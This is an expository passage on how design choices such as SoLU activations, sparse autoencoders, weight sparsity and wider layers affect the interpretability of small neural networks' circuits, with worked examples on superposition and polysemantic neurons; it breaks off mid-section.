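# Architectural changes that make the circuits of small neural networks easier to interpret

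## What a clean circuit is and why design could affect it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then, in most designs, applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each result. The best-known activation function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron is one unit of a layer's output after the activation function, and its value on a particular input is its activation. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are.

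A trained neural network can do its task, but it is not clear from its very large table of weights how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure that the weights carry out. They look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's units and connections that each carry out one particular behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark. Circuits in ordinary networks are usually hard to separate, because one neuron takes part in unrelated behaviours and one behaviour is spread over many neurons. Some researchers have therefore changed the network's design before training, hoping that it will learn circuits a person can read. They mostly work with small networks, which they can study exhaustively and retrain many times.

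### The parts of a transformer

Many of these small networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the later computation using a residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer updates. A layer reads from the stream through one matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another matrix. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

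In between, attention heads and MLP layers update the stream. An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a table A, whose entry A_ij gives how much position i takes from position j, and adds the sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j to position i. The vector x_j is the stream at position j, the matrix W_V selects what to move, and W_O determines where in the stream it goes. The heads of one layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It expands the stream into a wider hidden layer, typically with four neurons for every dimension of the stream, applies the activation function, and projects the result back down.

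Those widths create a bottleneck. Halfway through a fifty-layer transformer, twenty-five MLP layers have written to the residual stream, and together they have a hundred neurons for each of its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues inferred that the layers must somehow share dimensions.

### Features, and the neurons that mix them

The layers write features into the stream. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "inside a quoted string", but the term is hard to define more strictly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would include mixtures like "cat plus car". The second, properties that people understand, would exclude, say, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network has learned but no chemist has noticed. They tentatively chose the third, properties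 that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

A working assumption is that each feature has a direction in the space of activations. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. A feature is easiest to interpret when its direction coincides with a single neuron. A neuron that responds to only one feature is called monosemantic, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They concede that a paw and the front of a car could be related in some deep way, but say the simpler explanation is that the network has put several unrelated features into one neuron.

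### Five features in two dimensions

Why would training produce such a thing? The leading explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues built a very small network that shows the effect. It squeezes n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

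h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and the transpose of W reads the features back out. The vector b is a bias, a constant that training can set. In the artificial data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors on the features, each multiplied by that feature's importance.

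Without the ReLU, the trained network represents the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, because in a linear network the interference from an extra feature always raises the loss by more than representing that feature lowers it. With the ReLU, the network does the same when features are always active, but it represents more of them as they become rarer. For example, with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, it represents only two features when all five are always active. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it represents four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

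The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Take five directions of length 1, each 72° from the next, and set the bias to zero. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and features two steps apart by cos 144° = −0.81. Switching features on at strength 1 gives these outputs:

| Features switched on | Wᵀh, before the ReLU | x′, after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
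| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (two steps apart) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, the ReLU alone removes the negative overlaps, leaving only a faint false signal on the two neighbours. Training suppresses most of that signal too, by making the bias slightly negative and the directions slightly longer than 1. In the last row, features 1 and 3 nearly cancel each other, and the strongest output belongs to feature 2, which is absent.

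The pentagon works only because inputs with two or more active features are rare. When each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only about 2% have two or more. If each feature were active half the time, 81% of inputs would have two or more, and the pentagon would be useless. Elhage and colleagues also measure how much room a feature gets by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of the squared overlaps of all features (itself included) with that direction. For the pentagon this is 1/2.5, or two fifths of a dimension per feature.

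The same paper also trained networks to compute with features, not just store them. Each network had to output the absolute value of each input. One way to compute this with ReLU neurons is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature, so forty neurons would handle twenty features. When there were a hundred features and each was rare enough, the forty neurons approximated the absolute values of more than twenty, with several features mixed into each neuron.

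Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The exact geometry looks fragile. An informal forum post, *alternative models of superposition*, changed the loss to count errors only on the active features, and dozens of features then fitted into two dimensions. This is roughly what one would expect, since the loss no longer penalizes false signals on absent features. The post reports about thirty hours of work and little confidence in its findings. The trade-off between more features and more interference seems a safer lesson to take from the toy model than the pentagon.

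### Why some axes mean something and others do not

Another property of the toy network that matters for design is that rotating the two-dimensional space of h by any angle leaves the output unchanged. The rotation replaces W with OW, where O is a rotation matrix, but the output depends on W only through WᵀW, and (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. The pentagon can therefore sit at any angle, and the first coordinate of h has no fixed meaning, because a different training run could have produced a different rotation.

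More generally, if a vector has only linear maps on either side, one can apply any invertible matrix M just before it and M⁻¹ just after it. This can change the activations completely while leaving the network's output exactly the same. It applies to token embeddings and the residual stream, ignoring the normalisation step that most transformers apply when a layer reads from the stream.

A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The only changes that still preserve the layer's output are trivial, such as reordering the neurons, or scaling up a neuron's incoming weights by some positive factor and scaling down its outgoing weights to match. The architecture therefore singles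 out a set of axes, called a privileged basis, as it does for the hidden neurons of an MLP layer.

Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of a privileged basis by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy network. When features were common, many neurons came to represent a single feature each, and a person could read the matrix W directly. When features were rare, polysemantic neurons came back. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means, but it doesn't guarantee that the neuron has a single meaning. Even so, this small architectural change made the network easier to interpret when features were common.

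### Five things "cleaner" can mean

Researchers use words like "clean" and "interpretable" for at least five different properties, and a network can have one of them without the others.

The most familiar property of a clean circuit is monosemantic neurons, each of which responds to exactly one feature. Even if every neuron in a large language model were monosemantic and labelled, a single behaviour could still involve thousands of them. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in *Softmax Linear Units* that a complete set of labels would not give people a global picture of a model with millions of neurons.

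Small circuits are easier to measure. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, on a set of simple tasks, transformers trained with most weights at zero had circuits roughly sixteen times smaller than those of dense models with comparable loss. But small circuits can overlap. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. If two circuits of ten connections have five in common, editing a shared connection to change one circuit can also disturb the other.

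Someone who wants to edit one behaviour and leave the rest alone needs separate modules, meaning distinct groups of units that handle different parts of the task and exchange little information. Larger versions of the toy model come close to this without any added incentive. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, features tend to form small groups (opposed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra) that lie at right angles to one another, so features in different groups do not interfere. Within a group, the directions overlap much as they do in the pentagon, so the features inside each module are still in superposition.

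Some networks are simple enough that a person can calculate what they do from their weights alone, without running them on examples. Transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers are one case. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices of such a transformer and obtained a sum of paths from input tokens to output tokens, which can be written as tables. For each head, one table shows which tokens it attends to, and another shows which next tokens it then makes more likely. The tables are readable in the sense that one can look up any entry, but with a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. The method also requires leaving out the MLP layers, which do a large part of the computation in a normal transformer.

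The most demanding property is that an explanation predicts what the network will do on new inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) comes close to defining understanding this way, as using knowledge of the mechanism to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. The pentagon network's equations meet this standard easily because they predict every output, including the mistake in the last row of the table, although neither of its two hidden units stands for any one feature. Conversely, a neuron can seem to stand for one feature without meeting the standard. In the absolute-value experiments, many neurons had one large weight and several small ones. Such a neuron looks monosemantic when judged by its strongest activations, but the label does not fit the weaker ones.

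The other four are supposed to lead to prediction. Researchers measure them more often because counting neurons or connections is faster than testing an explanation on inputs that nobody chose in advance.

### Changing the design, adding a penalty, analysing afterwards

Researchers can try to make circuits easier to interpret in three ways, which the literature sometimes conflates. They can change the architecture, for instance the activation function, the width of a layer or the connections it allows. They can keep the architecture and add a penalty to the loss, so that training favours different weights. Or they can leave the network unchanged and analyse it after training.

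In the toy model, adding λ‖h‖₁ to the loss, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations, removes superposition. In effect, it deletes the features below a certain importance, and the error on the task rises. A penalty of this kind also creates a privileged basis without changing the architecture, because a sum of absolute values depends on the axes. For example, the vector (1, 0) has a sum of 1, and the same vector rotated by 45° has a sum of 1.41.

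The usual tool for analysis after training is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a very long list. It leaves the original network unchanged but may describe it inaccurately. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4 with a list of 16 million directions. When the researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model, its loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so the reconstruction had left out information the model used.

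People combine these approaches, which makes it hard to tell which one made a circuit cleaner. Pruning, for example, removes units or connections from a finished network while keeping its performance on one task, and it will shrink the circuits of almost any network. A small circuit after pruning is evidence for a design only if someone compares it with the circuit of an ordinary network of similar quality pruned in the same way, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* did.

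### The argument for designing readable networks

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues argue for changing the architecture. They compare the interpretability researcher to someone who is reverse-engineering a program and also designs the hardware it runs on, and so could choose hardware that makes programs easier to take apart.

The argument assumes that networks that perform equally well may differ greatly in how readable they are. The matrix trick with M and M⁻¹ proves that a tidy linear representation can be scrambled without reducing performance. But the argument also requires that the tangled networks training normally produces have tidy counterparts that work as well, and only experiments can show that these exist.

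This also requires architecture to influence which of these networks training finds. The hidden ReLU in the toy model is some evidence that it does. In the softmax paper, a new activation function and an extra normalisation step left a transformer's loss about the same but increased the share of neurons that people could quickly explain.

Elhage and colleagues' intuition is that avoiding superposition during training, if it is possible at all, should be easier than dealing with it later. That would be a reason to address it in the network's design. Reverse-engineering the network would still be a large project, but a more feasible one.

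The last requirement is that the readable design performs nearly as well as a standard one. Without this requirement, one could simply replace any network with a linear regression, which is perfectly readable but performs poorly. A company that already spends millions of dollars on a training run would have to spend millions more to make up for a worse architecture. Elhage and colleagues doubt that many would agree to this, even for a dramatic gain in interpretability.

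The argument is weakest here because superposition may be useful to the network, in which case a design that prevents it removes something the network was using. Language contains an enormous number of rare features. For example, many of the people a language model has features for appear less than once in a million tokens. Superposition lets such features share neurons with almost no risk of two being active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that a network that uses superposition may therefore perform like a much larger one that does not.

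Later work on scaling supports the same conclusion. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. In its toy model, a network without superposition represents the most frequent features perfectly and ignores the others, while strong superposition makes the loss fall steadily as the model grows. The proposed explanation is that directions spread evenly through m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference, and the loss should fall in proportion. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats experiments on language models as support for this law. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says that the measurements fit a particular interpretation of the model's final output layer but do not show that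 superposition drives the loss in the rest of the network. This caution seems right, but even the weaker interpretation makes it unlikely that superposition is an accident that can be removed without hurting performance.

Elhage and colleagues have two replies. First, slightly reducing superposition should barely increase the loss, because training stops where slightly more or less superposition no longer improves it, and near such a point small changes have little effect. This argument applies only to small reductions. Second, superposition saves neurons, but developers pay for arithmetic. A network with many more neurons that skipped the inactive ones could give each feature its own neuron while doing a similar amount of arithmetic. How far engineers can take this approach is an open question.

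As of January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that many attempts to make activations interpretable by design had performed worse than ordinary networks and had still let superposition "sneak through". Even if a design prevents superposition among the neurons of an MLP layer, it may remain in the residual stream, across attention heads, or in activations too small for anyone to have checked.

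## Activation functions that make neurons compete

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, was an early attempt at a readable design, and it shows how superposition can get back in. It changes the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers. Many transformers use a function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 for very negative numbers to 1 for large positive ones, so GeLU is roughly a ReLU with a rounded corner. It treats each neuron on its own. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole hidden layer:

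SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the vector of the neurons' values before the activation function. The softmax for neuron i is e^(x_i) divided by the sum of e^(x_j) over every neuron j in the layer, so the softmax values are positive and add up to 1. Each neuron's value is multiplied by its own softmax value. A large value on one neuron therefore shrinks the activations of all the others, much as an active nerve cell can inhibit its neighbours.

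### One strong neuron against several weak ones

With four neurons, the effect is easy to compute:

| Before the activation function | After GeLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4.00, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |

In the first row, e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, so the first neuron's share is 54.6 / 57.6 = 0.95, and it keeps nearly all of its value. In the second row, each neuron has a share of one quarter. A spread-out vector shrinks more even when it starts at the same length. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) is as long as (4, 0, 0, 0), but it comes out with a length of 1 instead of 3.79.

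SoLU weakens a feature in superposition, which is spread across several neurons, before it reaches the next layer, while a feature with its own neuron gets through. This should make training more likely to line features up with neurons. A drawback, shown in the third row, is that two strong neurons halve each other's outputs even if each represents exactly one feature.

Real layers have thousands of neurons, which makes the competition much stronger. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, a neuron with a value of 4 would keep less than 2% of it if all the others were at 0. To keep half, it would have to reach about 8, unless training pushed the other neurons well below zero.

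### The normalisation step that undoes the suppression

SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues found that adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU removed this loss. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift.

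They trained models with and without this combination, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). At every size, the SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large. Scores on standard language tests were similar, although SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. The team had not tuned any settings for SoLU, so the comparison is probably not biased in its favour.

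The original purpose of the LayerNorm was to keep the activations at a sensible scale. The team later came to believe that it also lets superposition back in, and a short derivation shows how. LayerNorm ignores the overall size of its input, because multiplying every entry by the same positive number multiplies the standard deviation by that number as well, and the two cancel. Now write Z for the sum of e^(x_j) in the softmax. Z is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it cancels too:

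LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

Dividing by Z shrank the spread-out vectors in the table, but it has no effect on anything after the LayerNorm. A network that used x · exp(x) from the start would produce exactly the same outputs. The softmax changes only the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones the team examined.

For example, SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which has a length of only 0.52. Without its trained scale and shift, LayerNorm then turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1), and it turns SoLU's output for (4, 0, 0, 0) into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). Both results have a length of 2, so the next layer receives the spread-out pattern as strongly as the concentrated one.

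Part of the design still works, because a strongly active neuron still drowns out the weak ones at the same token position. For example, the function x · exp(x) turns activations of 4 and 1 into 218 and 2.7, so the stronger neuron goes from four times its neighbour's activation to eighty times. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that a SoLU model has two tiers of features. In their account, features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, while the others remain spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no feature with its own neuron is active.

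### The rating experiment

Elhage and colleagues rated neurons by hand to find out whether they had become easier to interpret. At each of five model sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), they drew 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model. They drew another 60 from a 16-layer model trained with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, for a total of 660.

Three of the paper's authors rated the neurons without knowing which model each one came from. For each neuron, the rater saw about twenty text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, in which the neuron was strongly active, with the relevant tokens highlighted. The rater had one or two minutes to look for a single rule or category, such as "any phrase relating to music", that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. If the rater found one, the neuron counted as interpretable.

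In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, a gap of nine percentage points is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues do not know why the gain shrank. They suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes, or that SoLU may have less effect on the training of very deep models.

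The model with only the LayerNorm scored about halfway between the other two, so some of the gain may come from the LayerNorm rather than SoLU. Sixty neurons are too few to estimate how much. One rater accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons and the other two each accepted about 40%, while all three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons. The stricter rater seems to have been less willing to ignore weak activations.

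The raters saw few counterexamples. If a neuron seemed to respond to phrases about music, they could not check whether other phrases about music failed to activate it, unless those phrases appeared in the same snippets. Elhage and colleagues accepted the resulting errors so that they could cover hundreds of neurons.

One-layer models allow a better check because each neuron affects the output only through its own weights. Multiplying these weights by the unembedding matrix shows which next tokens the neuron makes more likely. One neuron in a one-layer SoLU model fired on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of random mixed-case strings and lowered that of common English words. The activations and weights are consistent with each other, which makes this a small but complete circuit that recognizes base64 text and predicts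 more of it.

SoLU seems to have helped most in the early layers of larger models, where the team had previously made almost no progress. For example, they found three early neurons that respond to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but not in English.

### Evidence of hidden features

Elhage and colleagues looked for the second tier of features by comparing neurons' activations, both weak and strong, before and after the LayerNorm. Among neurons that seemed interpretable, many more activations did not fit the neuron's apparent meaning after the LayerNorm than before it, and most of these were weak.

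One author tried to measure this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. At low activation levels, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The result is informal, because he did not sort the examples blind and tested only one neuron. But it is consistent with the derivation, and with the fact that the model got worse when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the LayerNorm could restore them.

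This weakens the main result considerably. SoLU makes the strongest activations in a layer stand out, and the raters judged neurons by their strongest activations, before the step that brings the others back. The team later added a note to the paper saying that they had become more pessimistic about the measure and that it is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. They still considered SoLU an improvement because they understood many more features than before. However, someone who reads only the clean activations may wrongly conclude that the layer contains nothing else.

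Other researchers have found SoLU models useful. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a six-layer SoLU model to develop an automatic method for describing neurons, because the model's neurons were supposed to be easier to interpret. This choice shows that SoLU had a reputation for interpretability, but it does little to test whether the design works.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested the design in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, using small models with three and four layers. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trainable linear map and measured the combined model's loss. Feeding a SoLU model's residual stream into a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse, at every layer they tried. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much the hidden layers can represent, a difference that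 ordinary performance tests had not revealed. If so, the extra LayerNorm does not restore everything that SoLU removes. The joined models do not show what is missing, and the researchers caution that the result may not carry over to larger models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites the LayerNorm problem as a reason to constrain the whole network instead of a single layer, for instance by setting most weights to zero.

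### Why one active neuron can still be polysemantic

Another response is to make the competition absolute, so that only one neuron in the layer is active at a time. This makes it impossible to spread a feature across several neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports training such models and finding that their neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. The team, which overlapped with the one behind SoLU, had expected that a monosemantic model would be possible but would perform badly.

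They explain the failure with a small example. Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines the next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, so it can make only two predictions. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. In the other three quarters of cases it divides its probability among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always divides its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the layer has no superposition.

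| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the result for a model trained to minimise the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right token and 0 for the others). This loss is the same for both neurons. Bricken and colleagues note that the preference for polysemantic neurons comes from the loss function that language models use.

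The example depends on how common the features are. If A made up half of the data and the other three a sixth each, a neuron that fired on A alone would give a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for one that fired on A and B. In general, cross-entropy is lower when a neuron's activity gives more information about the next token, and in this example an on–off neuron gives the most when it is on about half the time. Most features of language are far rarer than that, so grouping them usually gives a lower loss. The argument also applies only when there are more features than neurons. With four neurons and one active at a time, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero.

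Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes cannot produce a fully monosemantic language model. They describe their experiments briefly and rely mostly on the one-neuron example. That example is a good argument that activation sparsity alone cannot fully solve the problem, but it doesn't rule out designs that make more neurons interpretable.

The team turned to analyzing networks after training. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 ordinary ReLU neurons. The autoencoder they studied most describes the 512 activations using 4,096 directions. Its training loss is squared error plus a penalty on the number and size of active directions, so it avoids the problem in the example.

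This time the rater judged examples from the whole range of activation strengths, to avoid the weakness in the SoLU experiment. He did not know whether he was looking at a neuron or one of the autoencoder's directions. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not guess what it represented. The median direction scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. One direction, unlike any single neuron, responds mainly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that direction is active.

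The autoencoder also found a direction for base64, the same feature that had its own neuron in the SoLU model. In this ReLU model, the neuron that best matched the feature also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. This suggests that SoLU did move some features onto single neurons, though the evidence is only one feature in two models trained on different data. The autoencoder is also incomplete. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept only 79% of the benefit it gets from the MLP layer.

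### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

Both teams started from the belief that the neurons of ordinary language models are a poor unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge that belief for circuits in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with a standard activation function, handles subject–verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

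They selected the neurons with the greatest estimated influence on this preference, set everything else in the MLP layers to its average activation, and measured how much of the preference remained. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce it almost perfectly, and removing only those neurons almost eliminated it. The circuits were about as small and faithful as those built from sparse autoencoders. Two models from Google's Gemma 2 family gave similar results.

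Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse for two reasons. First, they used each MLP layer's output after its projection back into the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Measuring the hidden neurons instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. The rest of the gap came from the usual method of estimating influence, which averages gradients over several steps between two inputs and is noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead froze each nonlinearity at the value it had on the given input and computed a single gradient through this simpler model. They used it only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits on the original model.

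A new activation function may be unnecessary if the aim is a small circuit. None of the SoLU experiments compared the circuits of SoLU models with those of ordinary models.

But even a small circuit can consist of neurons that are hard to interpret. One of the most influential neurons for subject–verb agreement takes positive values on the English word "it" and negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is positive at the end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. Such neurons could plausibly help with grammatical number, but calling them monosemantic would be a stretch. In a second task, where the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still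 has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Ordinary models have also changed since the SoLU experiments. Llama's MLP layers are gated, so each neuron multiplies two different readings of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let models represent more features while keeping their activations sparse. If they are right, gating may provide some of the benefit that SoLU was meant to bring, though engineers adopted it for other reasons.

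*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares these gated neurons with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. The neurons were about as monosemantic as the transcoder's features when judged by their strongest activations, but clearly more polysemantic over the full range of activations. The gated models were not designed to be readable, but they show the same pattern that made the SoLU ratings misleading.

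They also found that many transcoder features are almost copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most models they tested, these copies account for around half or more of all feature activity, but the early layers have very few. They suggest this may be because early neurons are more polysemantic. SoLU also seemed to help most in the early layers, so those layers are probably the best place to look for any remaining benefit from a different activation function.

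Ordinary neurons do worst on narrow features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the transcoder feature or neuron that best detected the phrase and checked whether it fired on that phrase in the text that activated it most. The transcoder features did so for 76% of the phrases, and the neurons for almost none. The exception was 20% for neurons in a model that has far more of them because it divides its MLP layers among many separate experts.

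## Wider layers and expert selection

That exception fits the simple explanation that neurons are polysemantic because there are too few of them for each feature to have its own. If this is right, a wider layer should separate the features, and running only a few of its neurons on each input could keep the extra arithmetic small.

### Equal loss, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested the effect of width on a network that has to undo superposition. They generated 512 artificial features, each present with probability 1/64 and, when present, with a random strength between 0 and 1. About eight are therefore present at once. A fixed random matrix P squeezes the list of strengths f into 64 numbers, and the network tries to recover it:

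x = Pf

h = ReLU(L₁x + b)

y = L₂h

The loss is the squared error between y and f. The bottleneck here is the 64 inputs, rather than the hidden layer as in the toy model of superposition, so the researchers could change the number of neurons in h without changing how much information h receives.

Jermyn and colleagues could measure monosemanticity directly because they had made the features themselves. They switched on one feature at a time and divided each neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. They counted a neuron as monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999, so a second response 1% as strong as the first would disqualify it. This is much stricter than the SoLU ratings, in which weak responses barely counted.

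They then trained networks with 1,024 neurons, varying only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The final losses were almost identical, but the neurons differed with the learning rate. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these responded to the majority of the features. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

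In this task, then, tangled networks do have tidy counterparts that work as well, and ordinary training sometimes finds them.

### Starting with every neuron silent

Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic neurons had positive ones. A negative bias keeps a neuron at zero until its input is large enough to overcome the bias, which filters out the false signals that overlapping features produce in each other's neurons. Random unit vectors in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, and eight active features produce a false signal of around 0.2. In one trained network, the monosemantic neurons did not respond to features weaker than about 0.4. When features were four times rarer, which should halve the false signal, this threshold fell to about 0.3.

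Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to steer training. They started all the biases near −1, low enough that no neuron fires. A network in this state cannot learn, because small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so they also made the biases decay slowly towards zero. Once some neurons began to fire, the network could learn through ordinary training. They switched off the decay for the second half of training so that the network would end at a minimum of the original loss.

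With this procedure, every learning rate tested gave a highly monosemantic network with about the same loss as before. The best network trained with an L1 penalty on the activations was about as monosemantic, but its loss was no lower. The steered and tangled networks have the same architecture and differ only in starting point and training schedule, so some of the benefits people hope to get from a new architecture may be available without one.

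However, the procedure is fragile. In a second task, where the network had to output absolute values, starting with negative biases worked reliably only with a slower decay or a high learning rate. The researchers think the biases otherwise rise before the network has learned enough. They also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

### What the extra neurons cost

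Adding neurons lowered the loss until there were about 512, one for each feature. Beyond that, adding more hardly lowered the loss, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. Steering slightly raised the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and lowered it in wider ones. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons.

Even in this task, widening the layer helps only up to a point. The layer has 64 inputs, and monosemantic neurons became rarer as the average number of features present approached 64. At about 128, almost none were left. At that point, the 64 input values no longer contain enough information to recover the features exactly, however many neurons the layer has. The MLP layers of a transformer may have a similar limit, because their input, the residual stream, is narrower than their hidden layers.

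The extra neurons also require more compute. Each has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so doubling the width doubles the arithmetic. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by removing random connections before training, but the loss rose so much that dense layers did better for the same compute. Random removal is crude, and learning during training which connections to keep might work better as the network widens at a fixed number of nonzero weights.

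Nobody knows how many neurons a language model would need to give every feature its own. The autoencoder with 16 million directions still left out information that GPT-4 used, so a dense layer with enough neurons would probably take a great deal of compute.

### The leftover polysemantic neurons

Even the steered networks kept a small group of polysemantic neurons. There were 33 when the network had 32 inputs, 65 when it had 64, and 130 when it had 128. Jermyn and colleagues worked out what this group does.

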